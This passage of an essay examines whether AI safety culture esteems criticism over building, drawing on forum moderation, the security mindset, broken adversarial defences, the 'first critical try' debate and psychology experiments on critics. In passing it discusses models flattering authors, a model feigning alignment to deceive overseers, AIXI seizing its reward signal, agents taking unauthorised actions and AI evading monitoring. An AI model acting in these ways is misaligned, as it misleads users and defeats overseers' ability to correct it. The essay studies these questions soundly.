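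If he is right, rank protects a person, and the choice between criticising and proposing matters less. An established researcher can dismiss a newcomer's proposal without risk, but a newcomer who finds a flaw in a large laboratory's main research programme may be criticising a future employer. The complaint about safety culture fits the first case well and the second hardly at all, so anyone who tests it should record who was criticising whom. Psychology experiments can test whether readers think better of critics to begin with.

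### Mistakes that nobody finds

Suppose a critic persuades an author to drop an idea that would have worked. The author never builds the prototype, and the critic keeps a reputation for good judgement. If the critic had instead praised an idea that failed, people would have a failed project to remember. Officials who approve medicines face the same incentives, because people can identify the patients harmed by a bad drug but usually not those a rejected drug would have saved.

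The argument needs one correction, because when a critic rightly persuades people to drop a hopeless idea, nobody sees the months saved, just as nobody sees what is lost when a critic wrongly ends a good one. This removes the penalty for error, but it also removes much of the reward for accuracy, and it gives critics no particular reason to be harsh. Readers would give them a reason by taking harshness as a sign of intelligence.

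LessWrong moderators review every newcomer's first submission. *[New] Rejected Content Section* announced a public log of those they reject, usually with a reason, partly so that anyone could look for good posts rejected by mistake. The standard reasons include elementary material about AI, muddled reasoning and failure to address earlier discussion of the topic, and a moderator can send the explanation by ticking a box. One reader who went through the log found crackpots, an article in Chinese and somebody who heard voices at night, and respected the moderators more afterwards.

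The log covers moderators' decisions about first submissions, but not how commenters treat a proposal afterwards. It could still be used to estimate roughly how often moderators wrongly reject proposals. Someone could take a random sample of rejected posts that contain an alignment proposal, mix them with accepted ones of the same length, remove the names and ask researchers which deserve a reply. The researchers might, however, share the moderators' blind spots.

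### When proposals became cheap to write

Large language models (LLMs) have upset the first of these imbalances. A person with a vague idea can now get several thousand words of fluent argument, with equations and references, in a minute. LLMs have reduced the author's work far more than the work of finding the error.

eggsyntax, in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), wrote for people who had been caught out by this. A growing number believed that they had made an important discovery with a chatbot's help, often in physics, mathematics or AI, and usually without having published in the area before. Meanwhile scientists were "flooded" with claimed breakthroughs. The essay tells readers to show the work to a leading model that has never discussed it with them, without revealing that it is their own, because models tend to flatter an author. They should decide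 beforehand how much weight to give the answer. After that they should state a hypothesis that could turn out false, register a prediction and run the experiment.

This puts the work of checking back on the author. A commenter thought the advice too rigid, since plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment. The commenter proposed asking instead whether the author had done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists, beginning with learning the state of the field. The effort of writing used to show, by accident, that somebody had taken an idea seriously before asking others to, and either test does the same.

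LessWrong tried to use rules to restore the effort that writing a post once took. It adopted its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* because more and more submissions looked machine-written. The policy barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text and required established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. An alignment researcher could easily need longer to find the flaw in a plausible post of that length. The site revised its rules in 2026, as it announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, and now requires authors to put machine-written text in labelled blocks.

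References add to the reviewer's work. *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), a report from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, cites a study of specialist AI tools for legal research. The tools gave false information, or attached a real source to a claim it didn't support, between 17% and 33% of the time. If the errors were independent, a proposal that relied on ten such answers would have an 84% to 98% chance of containing at least one error. Legal research is very different from alignment research, and tools improve, but a reviewer who knows these figures has to check every reference or trust none of them.

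There don't seem to be good counts of AI-assisted alignment proposals, and eggsyntax gives no number. *A letter to the Editor*, by a newcomer to LessWrong, describes surprise at how many posts moderators had rejected as machine-written or probably so. The best evidence of the load on moderators comes from outside the field. SocArXiv, an archive where social scientists post papers before peer review, stopped taking most papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), said the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, push authors towards other outlets and allow time to write a policy.

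Under these conditions, a reader who dismisses most unsolicited proposals after a paragraph may just be short of time. This hurts newcomers with a real idea, who now look like the many more people without one. Models can also write objections, but a model told to be brutal will find fault with any proposal, which doesn't help readers choose between them. Cheap automated tests of the ideas themselves would help more.

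### What the mechanisms predict

The clearest prediction follows from the time imbalance. If answering critics drives authors away, those whose posts attract many demands for clarification should write less afterwards than those whose posts score equally well but attract few. The ban on Achmiz is a natural experiment, because the authors he questioned most should have posted more afterwards. The comparison would have to include only established authors, since the rules on machine-written text changed what newcomers could post over roughly the same period.

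If exposure is the problem, discussion should tend to move to places where fewer people are watching. Shah's private feedback seems to fit, but his reason was the work of writing for strangers. The theory also implies that frequent critics publish few proposals of their own and that pseudonymous authors are harder to discourage. Anyone could check the first of these against LessWrong's public record. Elmore's commenter would instead expect junior authors to get harsher comments than senior ones for work of the same quality.

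The logical asymmetry implies that authors will replace guarantees with claims about averages and odds, which no single case can refute, but it implies nothing about who gets votes or jobs.

If critics go unpunished for being wrong, they should keep their standing after an idea they dismissed turns out to work. Testing this requires proposals that someone attacked in public and someone else built anyway, and there may be too few for a useful count. The effect of machine-written text should be much easier to see. Rejections in LessWrong's log should have risen steeply since 2025, replies to unknown authors should have become shorter and more standardised, and a stranger's proposal should now need a working demonstration to get the attention that a well-written argument once got.

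## Security thinking and one-shot stakes as a case for criticism first

People in computer security openly admire those who break things, and some alignment researchers think their own field should do the same. If they are right, AI safety culture could esteem flaw-finding more than building without that being a problem, because finding flaws would be the skill the work most needs. Their argument has five steps.

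1. Some systems have to withstand an intelligent adversary, who searches for the rare conditions under which they fail.
2. Designers are bad at seeing the errors in their own designs.
3. A capable AI system with the wrong goals would act as an adversary of this kind.
4. The first serious failure of such a system may be final.
5. So people should show that they can break proposals before anyone trusts the ones they make.

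Computer security has long experience with adversaries and designers' blind spots. The claims about AI are more disputed. The conclusion also depends on how much people can learn from testing a proposal before they rely on it, which the list leaves out.

### Accidents and adversaries

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card the buyer could fill in with an address where the company would send some. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to anybody he named. He thought this way of thinking came naturally to few people, including engineers, because good engineers concentrate on making things work.

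Eliezer Yudkowsky used numbers to show how attacks differ from accidents in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment nonprofit he co-founded. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has a one in 10^2300 chance of causing trouble, so a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find one. Yudkowsky added that the attacker's hostility matters less than the search itself, because anything that selects strongly for unusual outcomes will push a system into states its designers never imagined.

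People learn little about security from ordinary tests. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier observed that a thousand users could try a product for a month and report how well it worked without finding out whether its security was broken. He wrote in *The Cult of Schneier* that a surgeon whose patient dies knows that something went wrong, whereas an insecure cryptosystem "works just fine" until someone takes the time to break it.

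He also distrusted designs that are improved only by fixing each failure as it occurs. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (1999), he imagined an engineer whose first bridge falls down after a day, the second after three days and the third after two weeks. The fourth has stood for a month, but few people would drive over it. Amateur cryptographers design ciphers in the same way. Someone who reads the fourth version of an alignment proposal, patched after each of three objections, may reasonably distrust it too.

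Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a wiki that explained alignment theory, uses terms from logic to contrast bridge building with security design. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, while a security designer has to find one that survives every attack an opponent can think of.

### "Show me what you've broken"

Charles Babbage noticed in 1864 that everyone who knew a little about ciphers believed he could make an unbreakable one. Schneier quoted him in *Schneier's Law* (2011) and added that designers who can't break their own cipher take this as evidence that nobody can. Schneier thought that when someone declares a system secure, people should ask who they are and what they have broken. A reader supplied the story of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann invented a scheme he thought was brilliant, and years later he found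 it in introductory textbooks as a code-breaking homework exercise.

Arbital applies this to alignment almost unchanged. It says that strong candidates for AI safety jobs are people who can pinpoint flaws in proposals, and that anyone who claims to be an expert should have a record of doing so. The page also describes an initiation for new researchers at MIRI, who had to write a simple program that would do something useful on an imaginary computer of unlimited power or, failing that, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do. A companion page, "Show me what you've broken", advises people who want to show competence in alignment theory to start by exposing demonstrable flaws in existing solutions instead of trying to solve whole problems.

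This advice to employers to judge people by the faults they have found is unusually direct support for the esteem claim. But it is evidence about one circle's outlook, not about how forum voters or other employers behaved.

The norm also holds critics to a higher standard than the complaint suggests. As Arbital describes it, critics should look for flaws they can demonstrate decisively, preferably in a mathematical setting, and researchers should attack their own ideas before anyone else does. One of Arbital's main examples is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of it. Because Hutter had specified AIXI exactly, everyone could agree that this followed. A commenter who only writes "this won't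 survive superintelligence" under a proposal has not demonstrated a flaw by that standard.

One reader of the companion page denied that modern cryptography works this way, except perhaps in cipher design, and called the norm "at best debatable" for alignment. The best evidence that a cipher is secure is usually that experts have tried to break it and failed. Elsewhere in cryptography, people can often give stronger evidence, such as a proof that anyone who broke the system could also solve a famously hard mathematical problem. The reader expected alignment researchers to be able to give stronger evidence too. Another participant replied that people in computer security gain great prestige by breaking a widely used system.

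Both can be right, because one was talking about evidence and the other about prestige. But if researchers can give positive reasons for trusting a design, finding them also takes expertise, so a record of breaking designs measures only part of a researcher's expertise.

Yudkowsky's own dialogue supports the same conclusion, dividing the security mindset into an easier and a harder half. The easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who worries that thieves will read the password file might encrypt it and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide the second one, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. But someone who finds a way to read the disk directly will probably get all seven.

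The harder half is to stop depending on the assumption that nobody can read the file. The system can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that it can compare with what the user types but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the password. The hash is an invention that makes the system's safety easier to reason about. So in Yudkowsky's account, people who can only list attacks lack the harder half of the skill, which looks a lot like building.

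The distinction also explains why people with this outlook take far-fetched counterexamples seriously, which authors can mistake for nitpicking. Companies used to send automated emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Then somebody registered it and began to receive their customers' bank statements. The companies could have avoided having to estimate how likely that was by using an address they controlled. Arbital compares this with NASA, whose engineers would fix a space probe's software even if it crashed only when seven planets lined up. It concedes that the same standard might be a waste of effort for a word processor.

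### Defences that did not last

Designers in machine learning have also missed their own errors. Small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier mislabel it, and researchers have published many defences against this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen later defences they examined, although the designers had already tried to attack their own work. Researchers reported in 2025 that stronger attacks also defeated most of the recent language model defences they examined.

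These results strongly support the claim about blind spots. The designers were competent, they knew that earlier defences had failed, and expert reviewers had approved their papers. Tramèr's team chose which thirteen defences to examine, so the two studies don't give a failure rate for all defences, but seven failures out of nine at one conference is still a high rate.

However, these studies support a particular kind of criticism, in which critics attack finished defences and report which ones fail and by how much. Somebody had to build each defence before anyone could break it, and the critics were often builders themselves. Aleksander Madry, who worked on the second study, had led the development of one of the two defences that survived the first. If the culture had discouraged all nine teams from building, the field would have lost those two defences as well as the seven that failed.

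### Whether a trained system is an adversary

In the classifier studies, people supplied the attacks. The comparison with security extends to alignment only if an AI system would itself look for weaknesses in the measures people use to control it. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* illustrates this fear with a bridge that searches for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits until it can bring itself down all at once. The essay also compares an AI system to prisoners who do jobs around the prison. If guards start watching office block 17, they can make the prisoners do useful work there, but any tunnel will now start in block 18. Similarly, researchers who get better at monitoring a model might make it more useful without making it safer.

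A commenter on the essay answered that people can try to avoid creating a powerful adversary. They would still need very low failure rates, since one accident could produce the adversary, but nothing would be working against them while they tried. The commenter expected AI to improve gradually, and would have been much less optimistic if a sudden jump had seemed likely.

One Arbital reader thought that its page conflated two worries. The first is that people might ask a system to maximise something and regret it when the system succeeds, as with AIXI's reward. The second is that training might produce a system with a different goal that happened to fit the intended one during training. The reader accepted both as real problems but saw no argument that the second resembles a security problem. A defender of the page replied that a system with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one.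 Like cryptographers, its designers then couldn't conclude that no holes remained just because they had fixed the ones they knew about.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, developed the objection in a 2023 critique of Yudkowsky. He read advocates of a security mindset as claiming that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will be difficult or valuable. He saw no reason why they should, because security engineers face an intelligence that hunts for flaws, while researchers training a model face mathematical regularities, which are not an adversary. Pope agreed that security thinking would be appropriate for people who had already created a misaligned AI, since they would face an adversary. But he thought research should be about how to avoid creating one, and that the field had made enormous progress on this. He cited work in which a language model called RoBERTa,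 given enough initial training, stopped relying on shortcuts in a small set of examples and began to generalise by the linguistic rules that people intended.

Pope also doubted that security intuitions predict machine learning well. Researchers can double a model's size or swap one model for another and often get something that works better, whereas an engineer who doubled a rocket's fuel or rearranged the steps of a password check would expect a disaster.

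One respondent accepted that training isn't an adversary but thought this changed little. Training searches possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may reason about how to respond to the researchers, even though the search does not. Researchers must choose the training data and objective before then. If most choices lead to a misaligned system, choosing well already requires asking how each could go wrong. Pope and the respondent therefore disagree mainly about what share of training set-ups would produce a safe system, which analogies with rockets and passwords can't settle.

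Other defenders of the security mindset pointed out that people still couldn't make even simple digit recognisers secure, and that crude tricks beat superhuman Go programs. A supporter of Pope answered that these are failures of robustness, not of goals. That distinction also limits what anyone can infer about alignment from the broken classifier defences. Another defender argued that current systems fail safely only because they are weak, as an angry kitten does less damage than an angry tiger. In 2026, laboratories disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, some of them against other organisations' computers. There is now direct evidence, not just analogy, that a trained system can behave like an attacker, though people survived these failures and could study them.

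The supporter of Pope also raised a point about which results earn esteem. Some alignment researchers had feared that a self-perpetuating process could arise inside training and take over the search. One person produced such a process in a toy example, but it seemed to go away when another person tried a more realistic version. The supporter believed that the first result had almost certainly reached more readers than the second. This is one person's impression of two small experiments, but anyone could check it, and comparing more pairs of results like these would show whether readers prefer a demonstrated failure to evidence that the failure doesn't occur.

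### The first critical try

Software companies can usually patch a security flaw after an attacker has found it. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, that alignment researchers may not get that chance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.) He says that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", which is the first time a system operates at a level of intelligence where it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from this, and that people with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

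He grants that people can learn many things from weaker systems first, but he worries that the lessons won't carry over, because a system at the dangerous level has options that the weaker ones lacked. His main example of a problem that may not appear until late is a model that behaves well only to deceive its overseers. Such a model could pass every test of its behaviour. Researchers could try to cause such problems early to study them, but they would have to foresee all the deadly ones, and their remedies would have to keep working outside the laboratory.

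*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several objections to this. Paul Christiano distinguishes having to succeed on the first critical try from being unable to learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. He expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error. Another researcher quoted there thinks AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to correct them.

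Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), uses the phrase for the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing succeeded because engineers had worked in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. He thinks a core part of the concern is that AI may offer no such settings. Another critic thought "last try" would be a better name, since people will have made many attempts to align AI systems before one becomes powerful enough to disempower them.

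*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that AGI won't arrive at a single moment, because AI systems are strong in some areas and weak in others and businesses adopt them unevenly. It recommends defence in depth, meaning several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses. Yudkowsky's dialogue allows for extra lines of defence but argues that there must be a main one that people expect to hold by itself.

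The choice between these views affects what a critic achieves by finding a flaw. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If the same trick defeats all of them, as with the seven hidden keys, one in ten gets through. When safeguards are fairly independent, a proposal with a known flaw may still be worth building as one layer, and the critic who found the flaw has helped decide what the next layer should cover. When they aren't, or when the proposal is supposed to be the main defence, the same flaw may be a good reason to drop it.

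### Adding irreversible failure to the calculation

The earlier comparison of a lenient and a strict screen assumed that testing exposes every bad idea. Now let *m* be the share of bad ideas that survive testing, and let *D* be the harm that each of these does once people deploy it. The lenient screen sends 38 bad ideas to testing and the strict one 4.75, a difference of 33.25. With V still the value of a good idea and c the cost of a test, the lenient screen wins only when

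2.5V > 35.75c + 33.25mD.

Suppose V is 30c, where the lenient screen was best before. As D grows, the strict screen becomes better. But it still lets some bad ideas through, so if D grows large enough, even the strict screen does more harm than good and people should deploy nothing.

| Share of bad ideas that survive testing (m) | Lenient screen is best when D is | Strict screen is best when D is | Deploying nothing is best when D is |
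|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.4V | 0.4V to 3.7V | above 3.7V |
| 1% | below 3.9V | 3.9V to 37V | above 37V |
| 0.1% | below 39V | 39V to 370V | above 370V |

A strict screen for ideas is therefore the best of these policies only over a middle range of stakes. If D is the death of everyone, it lies beyond any of these ranges, and strict critics on a forum can't make deployment acceptable by themselves. People would have to reduce *m*, for example by attacking the ideas again after they pass their tests.

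Suppose that a second review, just before deployment, stops 90% of the bad ideas that survived testing and also wrongly stops 20% of the good ones. A lenient screen followed by this review yields 3.6 good ideas and 3.8*m* harmful ones. The strict screen alone yields 2 good ideas and 4.75*m* harmful ones. The late review gives people more good ideas and fewer disasters, in exchange for more tests. With V at 30c, this combination beats the strict screen alone however large D is. (This leaves out the cost of the review itself, but if *m* is small the reviewers have only about five ideas to look at.)

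High stakes justify being strict before deployment. They justify being equally strict about ideas only if tests can't catch the failure. Even then, a sound argument against a written proposal will still be sound after someone has built a prototype on a small model, and such a prototype endangers nobody. Raising the argument early saves the work of testing, which is useful but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

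Yudkowsky gives a reason for starting early anyway. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue, a company plans to think about the security of its trading drones once it has a prototype and a small pilot market. A security professional objects that robustness can't be added afterwards, and she expects a secure version to take at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less. A company racing its competitors will be reluctant to start again, and an outside adviser won't have the authority to make it do so. If she is right, a late review may stop far fewer than 90% of the bad ideas.

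But she also accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of resources when software "doesn't destroy anything important when it explodes". That exception clearly covers an experiment in which two current models debate a short story, but not drones that carry money. For the drones, she wants a co-founder with a security mindset and real authority, which means a critic who helps build the product from the start.

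The remaining disagreement is largely about *m*. Yudkowsky's arguments about deception imply that *m* is close to 100% for the failures that matter most, while Christiano's confidence in trial and error implies that it is much lower. The image classifiers show how much *m* can depend on who does the testing. Seven defences passed their designers' tests but failed when Athalye and his colleagues, who were skilled outsiders, had a working system to attack.

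## Psychology experiments on critics and on criticism

Psychologists have tested whether readers take harshness as a sign of intelligence, and whether people have more ideas when criticism is forbidden. Their participants were mostly students, and none of the studies described here tested AI safety researchers. Unlike forum anecdotes, experiments can change the tone of a review or the rules of a discussion while keeping everything else the same.

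### Harsh reviewers look clever

Teresa Amabile (1983), in *Brilliant but Cruel*, ran two studies of how readers judge the people who write book reviews. She used excerpts from real reviews, some positive and some negative, and also edited versions in which the balance of praise and blame changed but the content didn't. (One word can be enough, as when a "spare" plot becomes a "thin" one.)

*A Sad Fact of Life* (Thompson, 2014) describes one of Amabile's experiments. Fifty-five students, about half of them men, read anonymous excerpts from two reviews by the same critic in one issue of the *New York Times*. Amabile had prepared a positive and a negative version of each. The students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent and competent, but also crueller and less warm. Amabile told Thompson that they rated the negative reviewer smarter "by a lot", which is her description rather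 than a measured effect size.

Readers judged the negative reviewers to be more intelligent even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful, so they weren't simply giving credit for better arguments. Amabile acknowledged that earlier research, which used a different method, seemed to contradict her results.

Her experiment compared hostile reviewers with friendly ones, whereas people who complain about AI safety culture are comparing critics with those whose work they criticise. A reader can easily think a hostile reviewer is cleverer than an admiring one and still think the book's author is cleverer than both. On a forum, the nearest equivalent to her experiment is a pair of comments under the same proposal, one praising it and one criticising it. Her result suggests that the critical commenter will look more intelligent than the other,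 but gives no reason to think that either will look more intelligent than the proposal's author.

### Wanting to look clever

In two experiments that Amabile and a colleague published in 1982, people wrote more negative evaluations if the experimenters had made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing, or if they expected an audience of higher status than themselves. A newcomer commenting in front of well-known researchers is in much the same position. Justin Berg, who studies creativity in organisations, summarises the experiments in a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (2020), edited by Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller.

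In 2008, Bryan Gibson and Oberlander tested more directly whether people criticize in order to appear smart. They had 117 students, about two-thirds of them women, watch a short film and write a review to show to a partner. They asked some students to make the partner feel warmly towards them and others to appear smart. Thompson reports that those trying to appear smart wrote significantly more negative reviews. But the gap could also arise because the students who wanted to be liked held back their criticism. To separate the explanations, the experimenters would need a third group with no instructions about what impression to make.

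Gibson told Thompson that other researchers had hardly cited the study or followed it up. Gibson himself ran five related experiments with Elizabeth Poposki on hundreds of undergraduates, which Jarrett (2010) describes in *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others*. The students watched a short film and then discussed it over a webcam, in exchanges of 15 and 8 seconds, with an accomplice posing as another student. Students who were trying to seem smart thought the other person was less smart. If this also happens in longer discussions, a commenter who tries to impress may sincerely underrate the author.

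Berg combines Amabile's findings into what he calls the "cruelty incentive". He argues that insecure people can gain intellectual status by tearing down an idea, whatever its merits, and that this probably takes less effort than developing one of their own. The experiments support the two halves of this argument separately, but they were too short to show whether the status lasts.

### When the advantage shrinks

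The bias seems weaker in some everyday settings. Wu, van der Heijden and Korfiatis, in *The Influences of Negativity and Review Quality on the Helpfulness of Online Reviews*, analysed 7,659 book reviews on Amazon's British site. They found that customers rated negative reviews as more helpful, but this bias disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. A forum vote is probably more like a helpfulness rating than a judgement of the writer's intelligence, so a raw gap in votes between critical and friendly comments could also disappear after controlling for the comments' length or quality.

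People who judge others negatively also tend to be less liked by those who know them. Scientific American reports a study by the psychologist Dustin Wood in which volunteers who rated others positively were more likely to be well regarded by their classmates. Volunteers with negative opinions of others tended to be more disagreeable, antisocial and narcissistic, and the pattern had changed little a year later. Wood's study is correlational, and classmates can dislike someone they think brilliant, as Amabile's students did with the reviewers. But employers and collaborators choose people they will work with, so being disliked may matter more in a small profession than in a ratings experiment.

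In a column published by the Association for Psychological Science, a writer argues from experience as an editor that a savage academic review makes the reviewer look bad and loses them a potential colleague. The column offers no data on what readers of such reviews think.

### Osborn's rule and the cost of waiting

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, thought criticism stopped people from having ideas. He told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve on each other's suggestions, and not criticise. In the terms of babble and prune, he wanted people not to prune during the meeting. He claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in such a group as alone.

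Taylor, Berry and Block tested this claim a year later. Their participants brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers pooled the ideas of people who had worked alone into "nominal groups" of four, counting duplicates once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones, roughly the opposite of Osborn's claim. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, all of which used groups of two.

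These experiments test the effect of working together. They don't test Osborn's rule against criticism, because people normally follow the same brainstorming rules whether they work alone or in a group. Diehl and Stroebe considered three explanations for why working in a group reduced output. People might leave the work to others, despite the rule they might fear what the others thought of them, or they might lose ideas while waiting to speak.

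The earlier evidence on fear was contradictory. Collaros and Anderson told some groups that every other member had experience of brainstorming groups, told others that one unidentified member did, and told the rest nothing. Groups told that every other member was experienced produced the fewest ideas, and members of both kinds of "expert" group said they were more reluctant to offer ideas. But Maginn and Harris told people working alone that three judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, and this made no significant difference. Diehl and Stroebe pointed out that the first result needn't involve fear, since people who think they are surrounded by experts may feel unnecessary.

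They then ran four experiments of their own.

1. They asked 48 schoolboys in Tübingen, aged 15 to 17, for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. The boys had 15 minutes. They produced more when they expected the experimenters to assess them individually than when they expected a collective assessment, but the gap between working alone and working in a group remained large.
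2. They made people who were working alone worry about evaluation, and these people produced fewer ideas.
3. They tested whether such worry had different effects on people working alone and people in groups, as it should if groups already suffer from it. They found no such difference.
4. They varied whether people had to wait for others to finish speaking. The waiting accounted for most of the loss in real groups.

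Waiting to speak probably hinders people's thinking rather than just limiting their time to talk, since groups tend to run out of ideas well before the session ends. A person who can't speak may forget an idea, decide it is no longer relevant or original, or lose their train of thought while listening to someone else. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups (2014)*, a review chapter on three decades of this research, also identifies turn-taking as the major cause of the productivity loss.

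So criticism, or the fear of it, seems to have a real but secondary effect on the number of ideas. Its effect on their quality is less clear. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, another review, concludes that groups produce fewer good ideas as well as fewer ideas. In Diehl and Stroebe's survey of experiments up to 1987, nominal groups scored higher than interacting groups in all six experiments that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but that total rises with the number of ideas. Experiments using other measures, such as average quality or the number of original ideas, showed no consistent pattern.

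### Groups told to criticise

*The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) tested Osborn's rule more directly by replacing it with its opposite, in experiments in the United States and France. The American participants were 265 women at the University of California, Berkeley, in groups of five. Four members of each group had 20 minutes to find ways of reducing traffic congestion around San Francisco, and the fifth wrote down the ideas. The researchers excluded one group that misunderstood its instructions, leaving 52 groups.

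The experimenters told all the groups to find as many good solutions as they could. They gave a third of the groups no other instructions. They encouraged another third to freewheel and told them not to criticise anyone's ideas. They also encouraged the last third to freewheel, but told them to debate and even criticise each other's ideas. Afterwards each woman wrote down any ideas she had thought of but not mentioned, and any new ones that occurred to her.

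| Measure | Debate compared with no advice | Criticism ban compared with no advice | Debate compared with criticism ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas in the group | More with debate (p < .03) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Ideas left unsaid | More with debate (p < .02) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| New ideas afterwards | More with debate (p < .01) | More with the ban (p < .01) | No significant difference |

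Nemeth and colleagues concluded from both countries' results that the instruction to debate was generally better than the ban on criticism. The American results alone support a weaker conclusion. The first column mixes the effect of debate with that of the encouragement to freewheel, which the debating groups also received. Only the last column isolates the effect of criticism. For ideas produced in the group, the published statistics imply an advantage of about 0.8 standard deviations for debate over no advice, but only about 0.2 for debate over the ban. With 17 groups under each of those two instructions, chance could easily produce the smaller gap or hide a moderate one.

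Berkun, in *In Defense of Brainstorming*, objected when a writer used the study to dismiss brainstorming altogether. He put the debating groups' advantage at about four ideas and noted that nobody had trained any of the groups to brainstorm.

Even so, the groups told to criticise did no worse than the groups told not to, which suggests that criticism did not sharply reduce the supply of ideas. It is less clear why some ideas went unsaid. Debate may have prompted ideas that there was no time to mention, or some women may have kept ideas back because they expected criticism.

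### Who criticises, and who judges well

The critic's rank may change the effect. According to the Rotman School of Management, Yeun Joon Kim and a co-author studied 225 creative professionals at a Korean organisation who had recently received negative feedback from a supervisor, a peer or a subordinate. Two months later, the researchers assessed how creative these people were at work. They also ran a laboratory experiment. In its summary of the research, the Institute for Public Relations advises organisations to encourage subordinates to criticise their supervisors, but to have supervisors hold negative feedback until a creative task is finished. It suggests that peers compare a person's work with that person's earlier work, not with a colleague's. This advice implies that senior researchers should be most careful about criticising a junior colleague's unfinished proposal.

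Berg's study of circus professionals offers some evidence on whether harsh judges are accurate. It compared their predictions of how much audiences would like new acts with the responses of a large sample of audience members. Creators predicted the success of other creators' acts better than managers did, especially for the most novel acts, which managers undervalued. Managers did no better than laypeople. Creators also liked the acts more on average, and this generosity was associated with greater accuracy. But they overrated their own acts, so the study supports asking other builders for their opinion, not relying on creators' judgments of their own work. A follow-up experiment suggested that part of the creators' advantage came from the habit of generating ideas.

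### How much carries over to a forum

The main finding of the brainstorming research has little bearing on the forums, because nobody there waits for a turn to speak. Authors write alone and others read the results later, much as in the nominal groups that did well. Fear of evaluation still applies, and it may be worse on the forums than in the laboratory. A proposal on LessWrong stays on the author's record, whereas Diehl and Stroebe's participants would never have to defend their suggestions about guest workers again. Feeling unnecessary may matter as much as fear. The newcomer in LessWrong's *Open Thread* who assumed that others had got there first sounds as if they felt more unnecessary than afraid.

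The experimental tasks also differ from alignment research. Anyone can suggest a cure for traffic jams, and a bad suggestion does no harm because nobody will build it, so brainstorming researchers could treat a larger number of ideas as a success. In alignment, testing an idea may take weeks and most ideas fail, so a group that produces fewer but better proposals could be doing well. The experiments don't measure how many ideas people went on to build, so they give only limited support to the claim about how people behave. They make it plausible that some authors don't post because they expect to be attacked, but the results from the American debate groups are evidence against the stronger view that open criticism usually leads people to produce fewer ideas.

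The experiments give more support to the claim about esteem, though only in a narrow form. Amabile's students judged strangers from a few lines about books, where no one could prove a reviewer wrong. Regular readers of a forum see the same commenters for years and can sometimes find out who was right. But readers who can't follow a technical dispute, or who are seeing a commenter for the first time, are in much the same position as the students. To them, a critic will probably seem smarter than an admirer, even if the criticism is no better than the praise.

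The circus study is the closest evidence for the harm claim, because it shows sceptical gatekeepers undervaluing original work that later succeeded. But an audience can tell whether a circus act is good by watching it, and a bad act does little damage. We can't safely assume either about an alignment method.

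## Stock objections to newcomers' proposals

People constantly judge AI alignment methods on public forums. These exchanges are good evidence of what critics say but weak evidence of how their criticism affects people because, unlike in the psychology experiments, nobody decides at random which proposals get harsh replies. Weak proposals presumably attract more objections than strong ones, and an author who stops posting after a harsh reply might have stopped anyway.

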